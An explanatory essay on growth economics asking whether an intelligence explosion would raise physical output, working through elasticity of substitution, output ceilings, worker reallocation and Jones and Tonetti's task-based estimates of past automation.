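# Would an intelligence explosion lead to an explosion in physical productivity and output?

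## What exactly is the question, and how do economists model it?

An intelligence explosion is a process in which each generation of AI systems helps build a more capable successor, and progress at mental work gets ever faster. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine far better than people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

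Good was writing about thought, but an economy also depends on physical work, such as digging ore, pouring concrete, driving lorries and lifting patients. If machine thinking became almost free and far better than human thinking, would the production of goods also explode, and would an hour of physical work yield ever more? This happens in some economists' models but not in others. Following these models takes only a few concepts from growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why output rises over the long run.

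### Production functions

A production function is a formula that gives output from the quantities of inputs used. In the standard version, which Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, take as their starting point, the inputs are capital (machines, buildings, computers) and labour, and doubling both doubles output. Economists often write it as

Y = A · F(K, L)

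where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity (TFP), meaning output per unit of combined labour and capital. BLS, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, computes TFP in this way, as real output divided by combined inputs. A restaurant that doubles its kitchen and its staff and then serves three times as many meals has raised its TFP by half.

Restaurants also show how inputs combine, and Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* uses them for that purpose: AI could improve the marketing and the food purchasing, but people would still have the physical work to do. How much would better planning help? That depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Take a restaurant that starts with one unit of planning, one unit of kitchen work and one unit of meals, and give the two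 inputs equal weight:

Meals = [½ · planning^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · kitchen work^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If AI raises the planning tenfold while the kitchen work stays the same, the restaurant serves 1.8 times as many meals with σ = 0.5, 3.2 times as many with σ = 1, and 4.3 times as many with σ = 2. When σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of planning and kitchen work.

Economists call inputs complements when the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1, and substitutes when it is above 1. When inputs are complements, the scarcer one limits output. A bottleneck input is one that keeps output finite no matter how much of the other inputs there is. Jones (2026) calls these inputs "weak links" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Trammell and Korinek put σ at no more than 1 for capital and labour as they are today.

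### How ideas enter

TFP rises because people find better ways of doing things, and growth theory has a second formula for that. An idea production function gives the rate of technological improvement from research effort and existing knowledge. The benchmark dates from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI research in this form:

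dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which technology A improves, R is research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β represents diminishing returns to research. The larger β is, the faster improvements get harder to find as technology advances. In AI research, for example, developers can remove duplicated text from their training data or correct the balance between model size and the amount of data, but they can make each of these gains only once.

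If the number of researchers is constant and β is above zero, the growth rate of technology falls as A rises. Steady growth therefore requires ever more research effort, which in Jones's account came from a growing population. In an intelligence explosion, the technology itself would provide that effort.

### Two kinds of task

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, turn this into a model with two kinds of work. Cognitive tasks are those that an agent can do purely by processing information. Physical tasks need something to be moved, made or touched. Each kind has its own productivity, and self-improvement applies to the cognitive kind alone. Writing A from here on for cognitive productivity, the equation is

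dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of A^φ, where φ is the self-improvement exponent. If φ is 0.5, a fourfold rise in cognitive productivity doubles the growth rate, so the next fourfold rise comes sooner.

The equation has an exact solution, which takes three steps. Gather everything that contains A on one side:

A^(−1−φ) dA = dt

Integrate from date 0, when productivity is A₀, up to date t:

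(A₀^(−φ) − A^(−φ)) / φ = t

Then solve for A:

A(t) = [A₀^(−φ) − φt]^(−1/φ)

When φ is positive, the bracket starts above zero and shrinks at a steady pace. A is the bracket raised to a negative power, so A grows beyond any limit as the bracket approaches zero. That happens at

t* = 1/(φ · A₀^φ)

Since A₀^φ is the initial growth rate, t* = 1/(φ × initial growth rate). An AI whose cognitive productivity was initially growing at an annual rate of 100% would reach the blow-up date in two years if φ were 0.5, and in ten years if φ were 0.1.

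For φ = 0.5 and A₀ = 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2)², with t* = 2. The table also shows the solutions for φ = 0 and φ = −0.5 from the same starting point.

| Time | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0 | φ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 1.8 | 100 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 1.98 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 3.96 |
| 2 | infinite | 7.4 | 4 |

In the first column of results, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into two units of time, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never adds up to more than 1. Ord recounts an early version of this argument, made by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. If AI researchers run on the computers they improve, and the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second takes one year and the third half a year, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

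At φ = 0, cognitive productivity grows exponentially, at a constant rate. When φ is negative, it still rises forever, but by a smaller percentage in each period; at φ = −0.5, it grows with the square of time. Aghion and colleagues take the negative case seriously because much of the evidence on past innovation suggests that innovation is getting harder. One reason is that human researchers have to master a growing stock of knowledge before they can add to it. This may not apply to AI, which might absorb far more of that stock than a person can. The other reason would apply to AI too. If the easy discoveries are made first, the remaining ones are harder for any researcher to find.

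Ord shows where φ comes from. Once AI systems do all the research, research effort is the amount of computing hardware multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it. If A is that efficiency and the hardware is held constant, substituting this product for R in the idea production function makes dA/dt proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so φ = λ − β. Self-improvement explodes if each gain in efficiency adds more to research than the growing difficulty of research takes away. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, φ is 0.5, as in the worked example. Ord cautions that this version describes getting more machine thinking from the same hardware, and leaves open whether the thinking gets any better.

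Researchers disagree about whether AI research meets the conditions for an explosion. In Tadepalli's simulations, which allow no growth in hardware or human researchers, an explosion occurs in 49% of cases. The infinity is a feature of the model, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach it.

### Two types of growth explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two ways growth could depart from its steady historical course. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without bound but remain finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Strictly, only Type II is an output singularity, though outside a model the term can mean at most a period of ever-faster growth. Futurists have used "the singularity" for both types. Aghion and colleagues interpret the writer Vernor Vinge as predicting Type II, and say that Ray Kurzweil,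 who puts the date around 2045, appears to expect Type I.

The self-improvement equation, applied to cognitive productivity, cannot produce Type I, since any φ above zero makes A infinite at t*. This follows from choosing a power of A for the right-hand side. Ord gives the counterexample dA/dt = A · log A, where the growth rate, log A, rises for ever but A is finite at every date. Starting from 2.7, A reaches about 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two and 500 million after three.

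Ord also has a more practical reason to doubt Type II. AI improves in rounds, and each round of design, training and testing takes time. If rounds have any minimum length, only finitely many fit in before a given date, and finitely many finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. The normal case is then growth that keeps accelerating without reaching infinity by any date. We also could not tell from early data which type was under way, because growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third is compatible with a path that never reaches infinity.

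### Physical output and GDP

"Output" can mean physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel, finished houses and working machines, or it can mean real GDP, the single number into which statisticians combine all those quantities. In an explosion, the two could grow at different rates. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth rate of the quantities of all goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. As Trammell (2026) explains in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, if a good takes 20% of spending, 1% more of it adds 0.2% to real GDP.

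Real GDP growth can mislead because it weights each good's growth by the good's share of spending. When a good becomes abundant, people value an extra unit of it less, and its price falls. If the price falls faster than the quantity rises, the good's share of spending shrinks, so its growth counts for less just as it speeds up. In Trammell's simplest example, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. While spending is evenly divided, real GDP grows by 3%. As food gets cheaper and quartets take 90% of spending, GDP growth falls to 1.4%, and in the long run it approaches 1%. Real GDP ends up lower than if nobody had invented the quartet, even though people have just as much food and also have music. Trammell and Jones (2026) also derive this result in *When GDP Misleads*.

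Trammell then extends the same mechanism to an endless series of goods, each of which becomes free and unlimited at its own date. By that date, buyers have moved on to newer goods that are still scarce, so real GDP growth never changes even though every good has its singularity. For example, anyone can already have as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, and people spend their money on new books.

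These constructed cases prove only that the two measures can diverge. Most growth models avoid the problem by assuming that rich and poor people divide their spending in the same proportions. Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, thinks the gap could be large in practice. He considers full automation likely, but still gives about even odds that real GDP growth will peak at no more than ten times its present rate. This is partly because spending may shift to things in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and the human touch, and their scarcity would hold down GDP without slowing factory production.

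The direct evidence on physical production is therefore the quantity of goods produced. Slow growth in GDP, or in TFP calculated from real GDP, would not rule out an explosion in output of the kinds of goods that exist today.

### Two channels from thinking to making

Aghion and colleagues name two routes by which an explosion in cognitive productivity could raise output. The first is through the production function for goods, where abundant cognitive work is a direct input alongside physical work, as planning is in the restaurant. Its effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical tasks. The second is through the idea production function, where AI invents better machines, materials and methods that raise productivity at physical tasks. Its effect depends on how strongly better thinking speeds up physical invention, and on how much improvement the laws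 of nature allow.

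## Could cheap thinking alone raise output without limit?

In the first channel, AI supplies ever more cognitive work to the production of goods while physical technology stays the same. Suppose at first that the numbers of machines and physical workers are also fixed. Whether output can then grow without limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ.

### The ceiling on output

Write P for physical input and C for cognitive input, where both more thinking and better thinking count as more C. The restaurant formula gave the two inputs equal weight. With a weight of a on physical input, it becomes

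Y = [a · P^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) · C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the cognitive term shrinks as C grows. As C goes to infinity, this term goes to zero and only the physical term remains:

Y → [a · P^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1/a)^(σ/(1−σ)) · P

This is a finite ceiling, proportional to physical input. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. At exactly 1, the formula becomes P^a · C^(1−a), which grows without limit as C rises. Above 1, the cognitive term itself grows without limit. The table shows output for equal weights and a physical input of 1.

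| Cognitive input | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 17 | 32 | 266 |
| 1 million | 1.999998 | 88 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |
| unlimited | 2 | 512 | infinite | infinite |

With σ = 0.5, a million times as much thinking doubles output, and a thousand times as much nearly doubles it. But a finite ceiling can still be high. In the column for σ = 0.9, output can rise to at most 512 times its initial level, and a million times as much thinking still leaves it far below that.

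The same formula gives output during an intelligence explosion. In the worked example with φ = 0.5, cognitive productivity rises through 4, 16, 100 and 10,000 and becomes infinite at time 2. With σ = 0.5, output at those moments is 1.6, 1.88, 1.98 and 1.9998, so output growth falls toward zero just as cognitive productivity is growing fastest. With σ = 1, output is 2, 4, 10 and 100, and it becomes infinite at the same time as cognitive productivity.

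When σ is below 1, cognitive work's share of spending also falls as it becomes abundant, like food's share in Trammell's example. In the example with σ = 0.5, buyers spend half their money on cognitive work at first, 9% once there is ten times as much of it, and about a millionth once there is a million times as much. Aghion and colleagues link this to the "cost disease" that the economist William Baumol described in 1967. Sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy while slow ones come to dominate it, so growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

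### Two meanings of "essential"

A car can't be made without steel, rubber and energy, but this common argument for the ceiling does not establish one. An input can be essential in the weak sense that there is no output without it, while output still grows without limit as other inputs increase. A ceiling requires a bottleneck input, which is essential in the stronger sense that a fixed amount of it keeps output bounded however much there is of everything else.

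At σ = 1, physical input is essential in the weak sense but not in the strong one. With equal weights, output is the square root of P · C, so it is zero when P is zero. But with any positive amount of P, enough thinking can raise output as high as one likes. Every car in such an economy would need some steel, but better thinking could increase the number of cars made from each tonne without limit. Physical input is essential in both senses when σ is below 1 and in neither when σ is above 1. At σ = 2, with the same equal weights, an economy with no physical input would still have an output equal to a quarter of its cognitive input.

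*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses "essential" in the strong sense, so every task is essential when σ is below 1 and none is when σ equals 1. Anyone arguing for a ceiling therefore has to give a reason to believe that a fixed stock of physical inputs can produce only a limited amount of output.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, find such a reason in robotics and neuroscience. They call anything that acts physically on the world an effector, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence reduces waste in how effectors are used, but once no waste is left, they are working at their physical limits and more intelligence adds nothing. Likewise, better teaching materials help a class only as far as the teacher and the classroom allow.

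This argument is persuasive for a given machine doing a given job, since an excavator can move only so much earth in an hour. It is weaker for a whole economy, where thinking also goes into choosing where to dig and which goods to make, and the gains from choosing better have no such obvious limit. As evidence from people, Kording and Marinescu note that cognitive ability declines slightly as earnings rise among the top 3% of earners, and that two future Nobel laureates were rejected from a famous study of children with very high IQs because their scores were too low. We can infer little from these findings about machines far beyond the human range. A person's pay is also a poor measure of what the economy would gain if thinking became abundant for everyone.

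### What cost shares imply

The weight a is hard to measure, but spending is not. Let s be the share of total costs that goes to cognitive tasks today, and Y₀ today's output. In a competitive market, each input's share of costs equals its term's share of the bracket in the production function. For physical input, that means

1 − s = a · (P/Y₀)^((σ−1)/σ)

Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) gives

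(1−s)^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1/a)^(σ/(1−σ)) · P / Y₀

The right-hand side is the ceiling divided by today's output. So if cognitive tasks became free and unlimited, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 this is 1/(1−s). The same formula applies to any set of tasks, with s as that set's share of costs. Jones and Tonetti use it for software, which accounts for about 2% of US GDP, and for cognitive labour, which they put at a third of GDP, assuming that half of all pay goes to it. The table adds a case in which cognitive work accounts for half of all costs.

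| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| Cognitive labour, one third of costs | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 38 |
| Cognitive labour, half of costs | 1.3 | 2 | 8 | 512 |

At their preferred value of σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises GDP by a little under a fifth. Jones makes the same kind of calculation in his own essay and finds that replacing all cognitive labour raises output by 19%, even if that labour makes up half of all inputs, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives Jones's elasticity as 0.2, and the formula then yields 2^0.25, or 1.19.

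Jones offers these numbers as illustrations, and the table shows that they depend heavily on σ. When half of all costs go to cognitive work, output rises by 19% if σ is 0.2 and eightfold if σ is 0.75. The remaining share of costs matters just as much. In one of Jones and Tonetti's long-run cases, 95% of tasks become free and people must always do the other 5%. Output then rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 3.6 at σ = 0.3 and 20 at σ = 0.5.

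These are all one-off gains in the level of output, and they could arrive quickly or slowly. In this model, further advances in thinking add nothing to output after that.

### Intelligence saturation in a full model

The formula so far treats cognitive and physical input as two simple quantities. Kording and Marinescu, whose paper brings together an AI researcher and an economist, build each of them up from workers and machines. Their model has three production functions, one nested inside another:

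- The physical sector combines workers and machinery, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6.
- The intelligence sector combines workers and AI capital, which replace each other easily, with an elasticity of 2.2. Returns diminish slightly, so that doubling both inputs raises the sector's output by 92%.
- Total output combines the output of the two sectors, again with σ = 0.6.

AI capital here means effective computing power, which is the amount of hardware multiplied by how fully firms use it and how efficient the algorithms are. An intelligence explosion would show up as very fast growth in AI capital. Workers move freely between the two sectors until both pay the same wage.

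Because σ is below 1 in the last step, the model has a ceiling, and Kording and Marinescu call the approach to it "intelligence saturation". They concede that nobody has directly measured σ between the two sectors. They take their value of 0.6 from capital and labour in US manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles physical input and labour resembles intelligence. The analogy is loose, because many factory workers do physical work and the paper itself assigns all manual jobs to the physical sector.

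With the paper's baseline values and a fixed stock of machinery, the three formulas give a ceiling on output of about 18 times its level before any automation. Unlimited intelligence contributes a factor of 8, and the movement of workers into physical jobs contributes the other 2.3. This is not a real-world estimate, because Kording and Marinescu give physical output a weight of 0.2 only to illustrate one possible path of wages. At 0.35, the highest weight they try, the ceiling falls to about 8 times. Still, the economy in their model can become many times richer than today's before output levels off.

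Automation affects wages in two opposing ways. When AI takes over some intelligence tasks, intelligence becomes abundant, which makes every physical worker more productive. But the displaced workers move into physical jobs, where more people then share the same machinery. In the baseline, with AI capital and machinery both fixed, the first effect is stronger early on and the second is stronger later, so wages rise and then fall as automation proceeds. A higher σ between the sectors raises output but lowers wages near full automation. Wages end up higher than without automation when σ = 0.5, but much lower when σ = 0.9.

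Kording and Marinescu then let AI capital grow while automation of the intelligence sector rises from zero to 100% over five years. If AI capital doubles every six months, it grows about 1,000-fold in that time, and wages rise quickly throughout and then level off. If AI capital doubles every 24 months, it grows only 5.7-fold, and wages rise more slowly but do not fall.

Both runs have the same ceiling on output, so faster AI progress only brings the economy to it sooner. If AI capital starts from its baseline value, then under the formulas output reaches about 98% of the ceiling after five years in the fast run and 61% in the slow one. Output in the fast run grows by an average of almost 80% a year over that period, whereas US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half. Evidence for a firm limit on output would therefore not by itself rule out a short period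 of extraordinary growth.

### Workers who change jobs

The ceiling on output is proportional to physical input, which includes human physical labor. If AI does all the cognitive work, former office workers can move into jobs such as driving, building and nursing, which raises the ceiling.

If 40% of workers do physical jobs today and the other 60% join them, the physical workforce becomes 2.5 times as large. Physical output then rises by a factor of 2.5^0.6, or about 1.7, assuming that labour's share of costs in physical production is 0.6, the elasticity of substitution between workers and machinery is 1, and the stock of machinery is fixed. This raises the ceiling in the example with σ = 0.5 and equal weights from 2 to about 3.5.

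The gain is smaller if extra workers need extra machines. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, the physical workforce grows 5.5-fold between no automation and full automation of the intelligence sector, but physical output grows only 2.3-fold, because the elasticity of substitution between workers and machinery is 0.6. Doubling the amount of machinery would raise the final ceiling on output by about 50%.

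Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show the effect of reallocation in its purest form. They divide all work into very small tasks that complement one another. People can do every task, and machines can do a fraction f of them, the automation share. Suppose capital becomes unlimited. The automated tasks then stop holding output back, and all workers concentrate on the tasks that remain. Relative to an economy without automation, output rises by a factor of

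(1/(1−f))^(1/(1−σ))

With half the tasks automated and σ = 0.5, this is 4, compared with 2 from the cost-share formula. That formula assumes workers stay in their current tasks. Here, workers from the automated tasks move to the remaining ones, doubling the number of people on each. Because these tasks need no machinery, this also doubles the work done.

Korinek and Suh also draw the boundary between cognitive and physical work differently. In their baseline model, tasks differ in how much computation a machine needs to perform them. Some tasks that people find effortless, such as walking over uneven ground, need a lot of it, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. An extension of the model treats cognitive and physical tasks separately, but they still regard computation as a major obstacle to automating physical tasks. Kording and Marinescu say the obstacle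 is the effectors themselves. After an intelligence explosion, cheap thinking would automate a task that is still manual because no program can control the machine well enough, but it would not by itself automate one that is manual because there are too few machines.

Korinek and Suh's figures support the second point. If the stock of capital is fixed and equal to the labour supply, automating every task only doubles output. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, it raises output elevenfold. In both cases, the number of machines limits output even though machines can do everything. One of their scenarios resembles an economy where thinking is cheap but physical work is not. In it, AI quickly automates a large share of jobs, perhaps the cognitive ones, while a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first because labour is no longer scarce. Once capital has caught up,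 labour is scarce again and wages rise along with output.

In practice, a software engineer needs time to become an electrician. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in a model of the US economy up to 2030. The model sets σ to 0.5, exposes only cognitive occupations to AI and leaves out rapid advances in robotics. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is then 32% higher than without AI and grows by 15% a year. Wages are 11.5% lower than without AI in cognitive jobs and 34% higher in other jobs. This gives people a strong reason to switch, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is still unemployed. Reallocation raises the limit on output, but the economy may take years to benefit in full.

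The move of office workers into physical work can also happen only once. After the last one has moved, physical input can grow only if the population grows or people build more machines. Machines that do manual work would change the problem. Bayesian Investor objects to Jones on this ground, arguing that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This holds if robots can multiply fast enough to replace people in those tasks, but otherwise robots become the bottleneck.

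### Virtual goods in place of physical ones

The opposing argument is that buyers can replace many physical goods with virtual ones. People rarely want steel or jet fuel for its own sake. A video call can replace a business trip, and a film at home can replace a night out. If AI made virtual goods good enough, people might meet more and more of their wants without physical input. σ for the whole economy could then rise above 1, even if σ for making a car or a meal stayed low.

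Kording and Marinescu think technical progress could gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, and so raise σ over time. In a third run of their model, they set σ to 1.33 and let AI capital double every 24 months. Wages fall before automation of the intelligence sector is complete, but then recover and can grow forever, because adding AI always adds to output. Because of the conflict between wages and output, they suggest taxing virtual substitutes for physical goods and in-person services while automation is under way.

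Kording and Marinescu note that about 60% of workers could work remotely at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, so a large part of production can do without physical presence. However, school districts that taught online did significantly worse than those that kept classrooms open. Schools put the remote lessons of 2020 together in a hurry, so this result is weaker evidence against a tireless tutor with superhuman skill. But schools also provide supervision and the company of other children, which are hard to supply through a screen at any level of intelligence.

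A σ above 1 is implausible at the extreme, because it implies that an economy could keep producing with no physical input at all. People need food and shelter, and the computers that supply the thinking need electricity and buildings. As virtual goods become abundant, people would presumably make the easy substitutions first, leaving wants that only physical goods can meet, so σ would start high and later fall below 1. The constant-elasticity formula rules this out by assuming the same σ whether there is twice as much thinking or a million times as much. Estimates from today's mix of inputs are therefore an uncertain guide to the limit on output, even if they are accurate for small changes.

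Virtual substitution, such as meeting in convincing simulations instead of travelling, may make people far richer by their own valuation, whether or not real GDP captures the gain. But it would not increase the output of physical goods such as aircraft, houses and steel, and may reduce it by lowering demand for them. With physical technology and the stock of machines fixed, better thinking can increase the quantity of physical goods only by removing waste, choosing better uses for existing equipment and freeing people for manual work.

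## What does past automation show about bottlenecks?

The ceiling on output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical tasks, which nobody has measured directly. Indirect evidence comes from economists' estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, and from what happened when one cognitive input, computing power, became millions of times more abundant.

### Estimates for capital and labour

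The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) measures how much firms shift towards one when the other becomes more expensive. If wages double relative to the cost of machines and σ is 0.5, firms use about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as much capital per worker, and labour's share of costs rises. If σ is 1, they use twice as much capital per worker, and the shares stay the same.

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution are below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite Oberfield and Raval (2021), who find values between 0.5 and 0.7, and Young (2025), who finds about 0.4 to 0.5. They also cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues, who argue for a mean of 0.3. If cognitive work accounts for half of all costs, this range puts the ceiling on output anywhere from 1.3 to 5 times today's level.

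Like Kording and Marinescu's value of 0.6, these estimates are only a proxy, because capital and labour do not correspond to physical and cognitive work. We can infer little about how easily better planning can substitute for concrete from how easily a factory can replace staff with equipment.

Jones and Tonetti argue that the estimates for capital and labour are, if anything, too high to use for the σ between tasks. When wages rise, firms use more capital on the tasks that machines already do, and they also automate more tasks. The estimates include both responses, but the σ between tasks covers only the first. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as upper limits and choose 0.3. This is reasonable as long as the division of tasks between people and machines stays fixed. If AI could take over physical tasks as well, automating more tasks would be the most important part of the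 response, and a σ that leaves it out would understate how far the economy could adjust.

### Fifty years of cheaper computing

According to a comparison by Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Over the same period, US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year, as it had since the 1870s. Electric light, the combustion engine and antibiotics had not changed that long-run rate either, even though many of the great inventions also automated some research work. Jones explains why faster computers did not speed up income growth with the example that they can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

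Growth could have stayed steady even if computing contributed a lot to it. Economists estimate an input's contribution to growth by multiplying its growth rate by its share of income. A 100-million-fold increase in computing power over 55 years is growth of about 40% a year, and computers' share of income has been 3% to 4% in recent decades, so computing would have added roughly one percentage point to annual output growth. This crude estimate is probably too high, since much of the computing power in homes and offices sits idle. Still, growth might have slowed without computers. Jones raises this possibility for all the great inventions of the past 150 years, and adds that AI might likewise only keep growth at 2% for a while longer.

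The share of income going to information technology in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti point out that an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1 predicts this decline for an input that becomes abundant.

However, the fall is much smaller than a low σ would imply. Suppose the economy now has 1,000 times as much computing, relative to everything else, as it had in 2000. With a constant σ, the ratio of computing's share to the share of all other inputs changes by a factor of 1,000^((σ−1)/σ). At σ = 0.3, this factor is one ten-millionth, so computing's share should have almost vanished. A fall from 4.3% to 3.0% corresponds to a σ of about 0.95.

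This is probably because people kept finding new uses for computers, such as navigation, payments and film editing, and each new use brought in more spending. If so, σ may be low for any fixed set of uses, while the whole economy adapts much better than you would expect from that σ.

Computing is also an imperfect test of physical bottlenecks. For most of those fifty years, computers did a narrow range of cognitive work very fast, and much of what limited their value was other cognitive work, such as writing programs, deciding what to compute and judging the results. An intelligence explosion would make that work abundant too. The history of computing therefore shows that automating a narrow range of cognitive work is not enough to cause explosive growth, but it does not show that automating all cognitive work would also fall short.

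### A model built from tasks

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the paper by Jones and Tonetti, separates the improvement of machines from their spread to new tasks. Its latest full version, from March 2026, is still marked as preliminary. In the model, output combines a large number of tasks with σ = 0.3. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes:

Output of a task = m · K + h · L

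Here K and L are the capital and labour used in that task, m is the productivity of machines at it, and h is the productivity of people. Both m and h vary across tasks and over time. A firm uses machines or people for a task, whichever is cheaper, so it automates the task once m/h exceeds the cost of a machine divided by the wage. A separate term, Z, multiplies the output of the whole economy and captures other changes, such as better-quality goods.

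People find new methods for a fixed list of tasks. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. The model represents the tractor as a rise in m for an old task.

When automation proceeds smoothly, replacing a person with a machine surprisingly adds nothing to productivity at the moment of the switch, because the firm switches just when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the person would not have. Jones and Tonetti compare a graduate today, working without a computer, with a graduate in 1950, and conclude that today's graduate would probably be only slightly better at inverting matrices or writing essays.

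TFP growth then has a simple formula:

TFP growth = growth of Z + growth of h + capital's share × (growth of m − growth of h)

Official statistics give TFP growth and capital's share of income, but not m, h or Z. To separate them, Jones and Tonetti use the automation rate, which is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that pass to machines each year. As tasks pass to machines, workers concentrate on the ones that are left, which raises their measured productivity, as in Korinek and Suh's model. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the calculation runs as follows:

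- The automation rate was 1.7% a year. Dividing by 1 − σ gives the resulting rise in labour's measured productivity, 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4% a year.
- Labour's measured productivity actually grew by 2.3% a year. This leaves −0.1% for Z and h together.
- TFP grew by 1.2% a year, and capital's share averaged 35%. Machines must therefore have improved faster than people by about (1.2 + 0.1)/0.35, which comes to 3.6 percentage points a year on the unrounded figures.

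The 3.6 points are a lower limit, assuming that newly automated tasks used at least as much labour as the average task still left to people. Moravec's paradox makes this assumption plausible, because work that people find laborious, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines.

Another finding supports the task model without depending much on σ. If we fit a standard production function with one kind of capital and one kind of labour, the productivity of capital appears to have fallen by 1.0% a year since 1950. That is hard to believe, given that technology advanced from mechanical calculators to smartphones over the period. The task model explains the apparent decline because, in the model, firms spread their capital over more and more tasks, leaving less for each. Young first reported the pattern, using a different measure of output.

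### Asking a language model what was automated

No statistical office records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each sector, they asked it for a long list of tasks that were essential throughout the period and that people could in principle do. Their examples for the car industry included engine assembly, windscreen installation and factory management. They then asked how far machines had taken over each task at roughly ten-year intervals, allowing partial answers such as 10% or 85%. The automation share f is the simple average over all tasks. For private business, it was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

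The automation estimates are the least secure part of the work. Even a historian would struggle to say what percentage of a task machines did in 1957, and the answer depends on how finely one divides the work into tasks. The results are sensitive to these estimates. If the true automation rate was half the estimate, the lower limit on machines' lead over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results.

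### Freezing automation in 1950

If firms had kept using machines only for the tasks that machines already did in 1950, while those machines improved as fast as they actually did, the output of the automated tasks would have become more and more abundant. Capital's share of income would have fallen from about a third to almost nothing, instead of rising to 42% as it did. Because better machines raise TFP only in proportion to capital's share, further improvements would soon have had almost no effect on TFP.

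Jones and Tonetti calculate that freezing automation would have removed at least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. TFP actually grew 1.2% a year, which raised it about 2.4-fold over the period. With automation frozen, it would have risen by only about 12%. They repeat the calculation for individual sectors, in most cases with a freeze in 1987.

| Sector and year of freeze | TFP growth per year | Machines' lead over people, points per year | TFP growth lost |
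|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950 | 1.2% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950 | 3.3% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987 | 1.7% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade, 1987 | 1.7% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software, 1987 | 1.8% | 3.8 | 50% |
| Computers and electronics, 1987 | 12.8% | 9.5 | 20% |

The sectors lose less than private business as a whole mainly because their freezes start later, leaving less time for losses to build up. Agriculture's freeze starts early, but it still loses less because capital already earned a large share of its income and machines' lead was smallest there.

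Much of the work in farming and car-making is physical, and machines in both sectors improved several percentage points a year faster than people did. This shows that physical tasks can be automated and that machines can improve at them quickly. But the improvement was far from explosive. With a lead of 5.5 percentage points a year, machines' advantage over people takes about 13 years to double.

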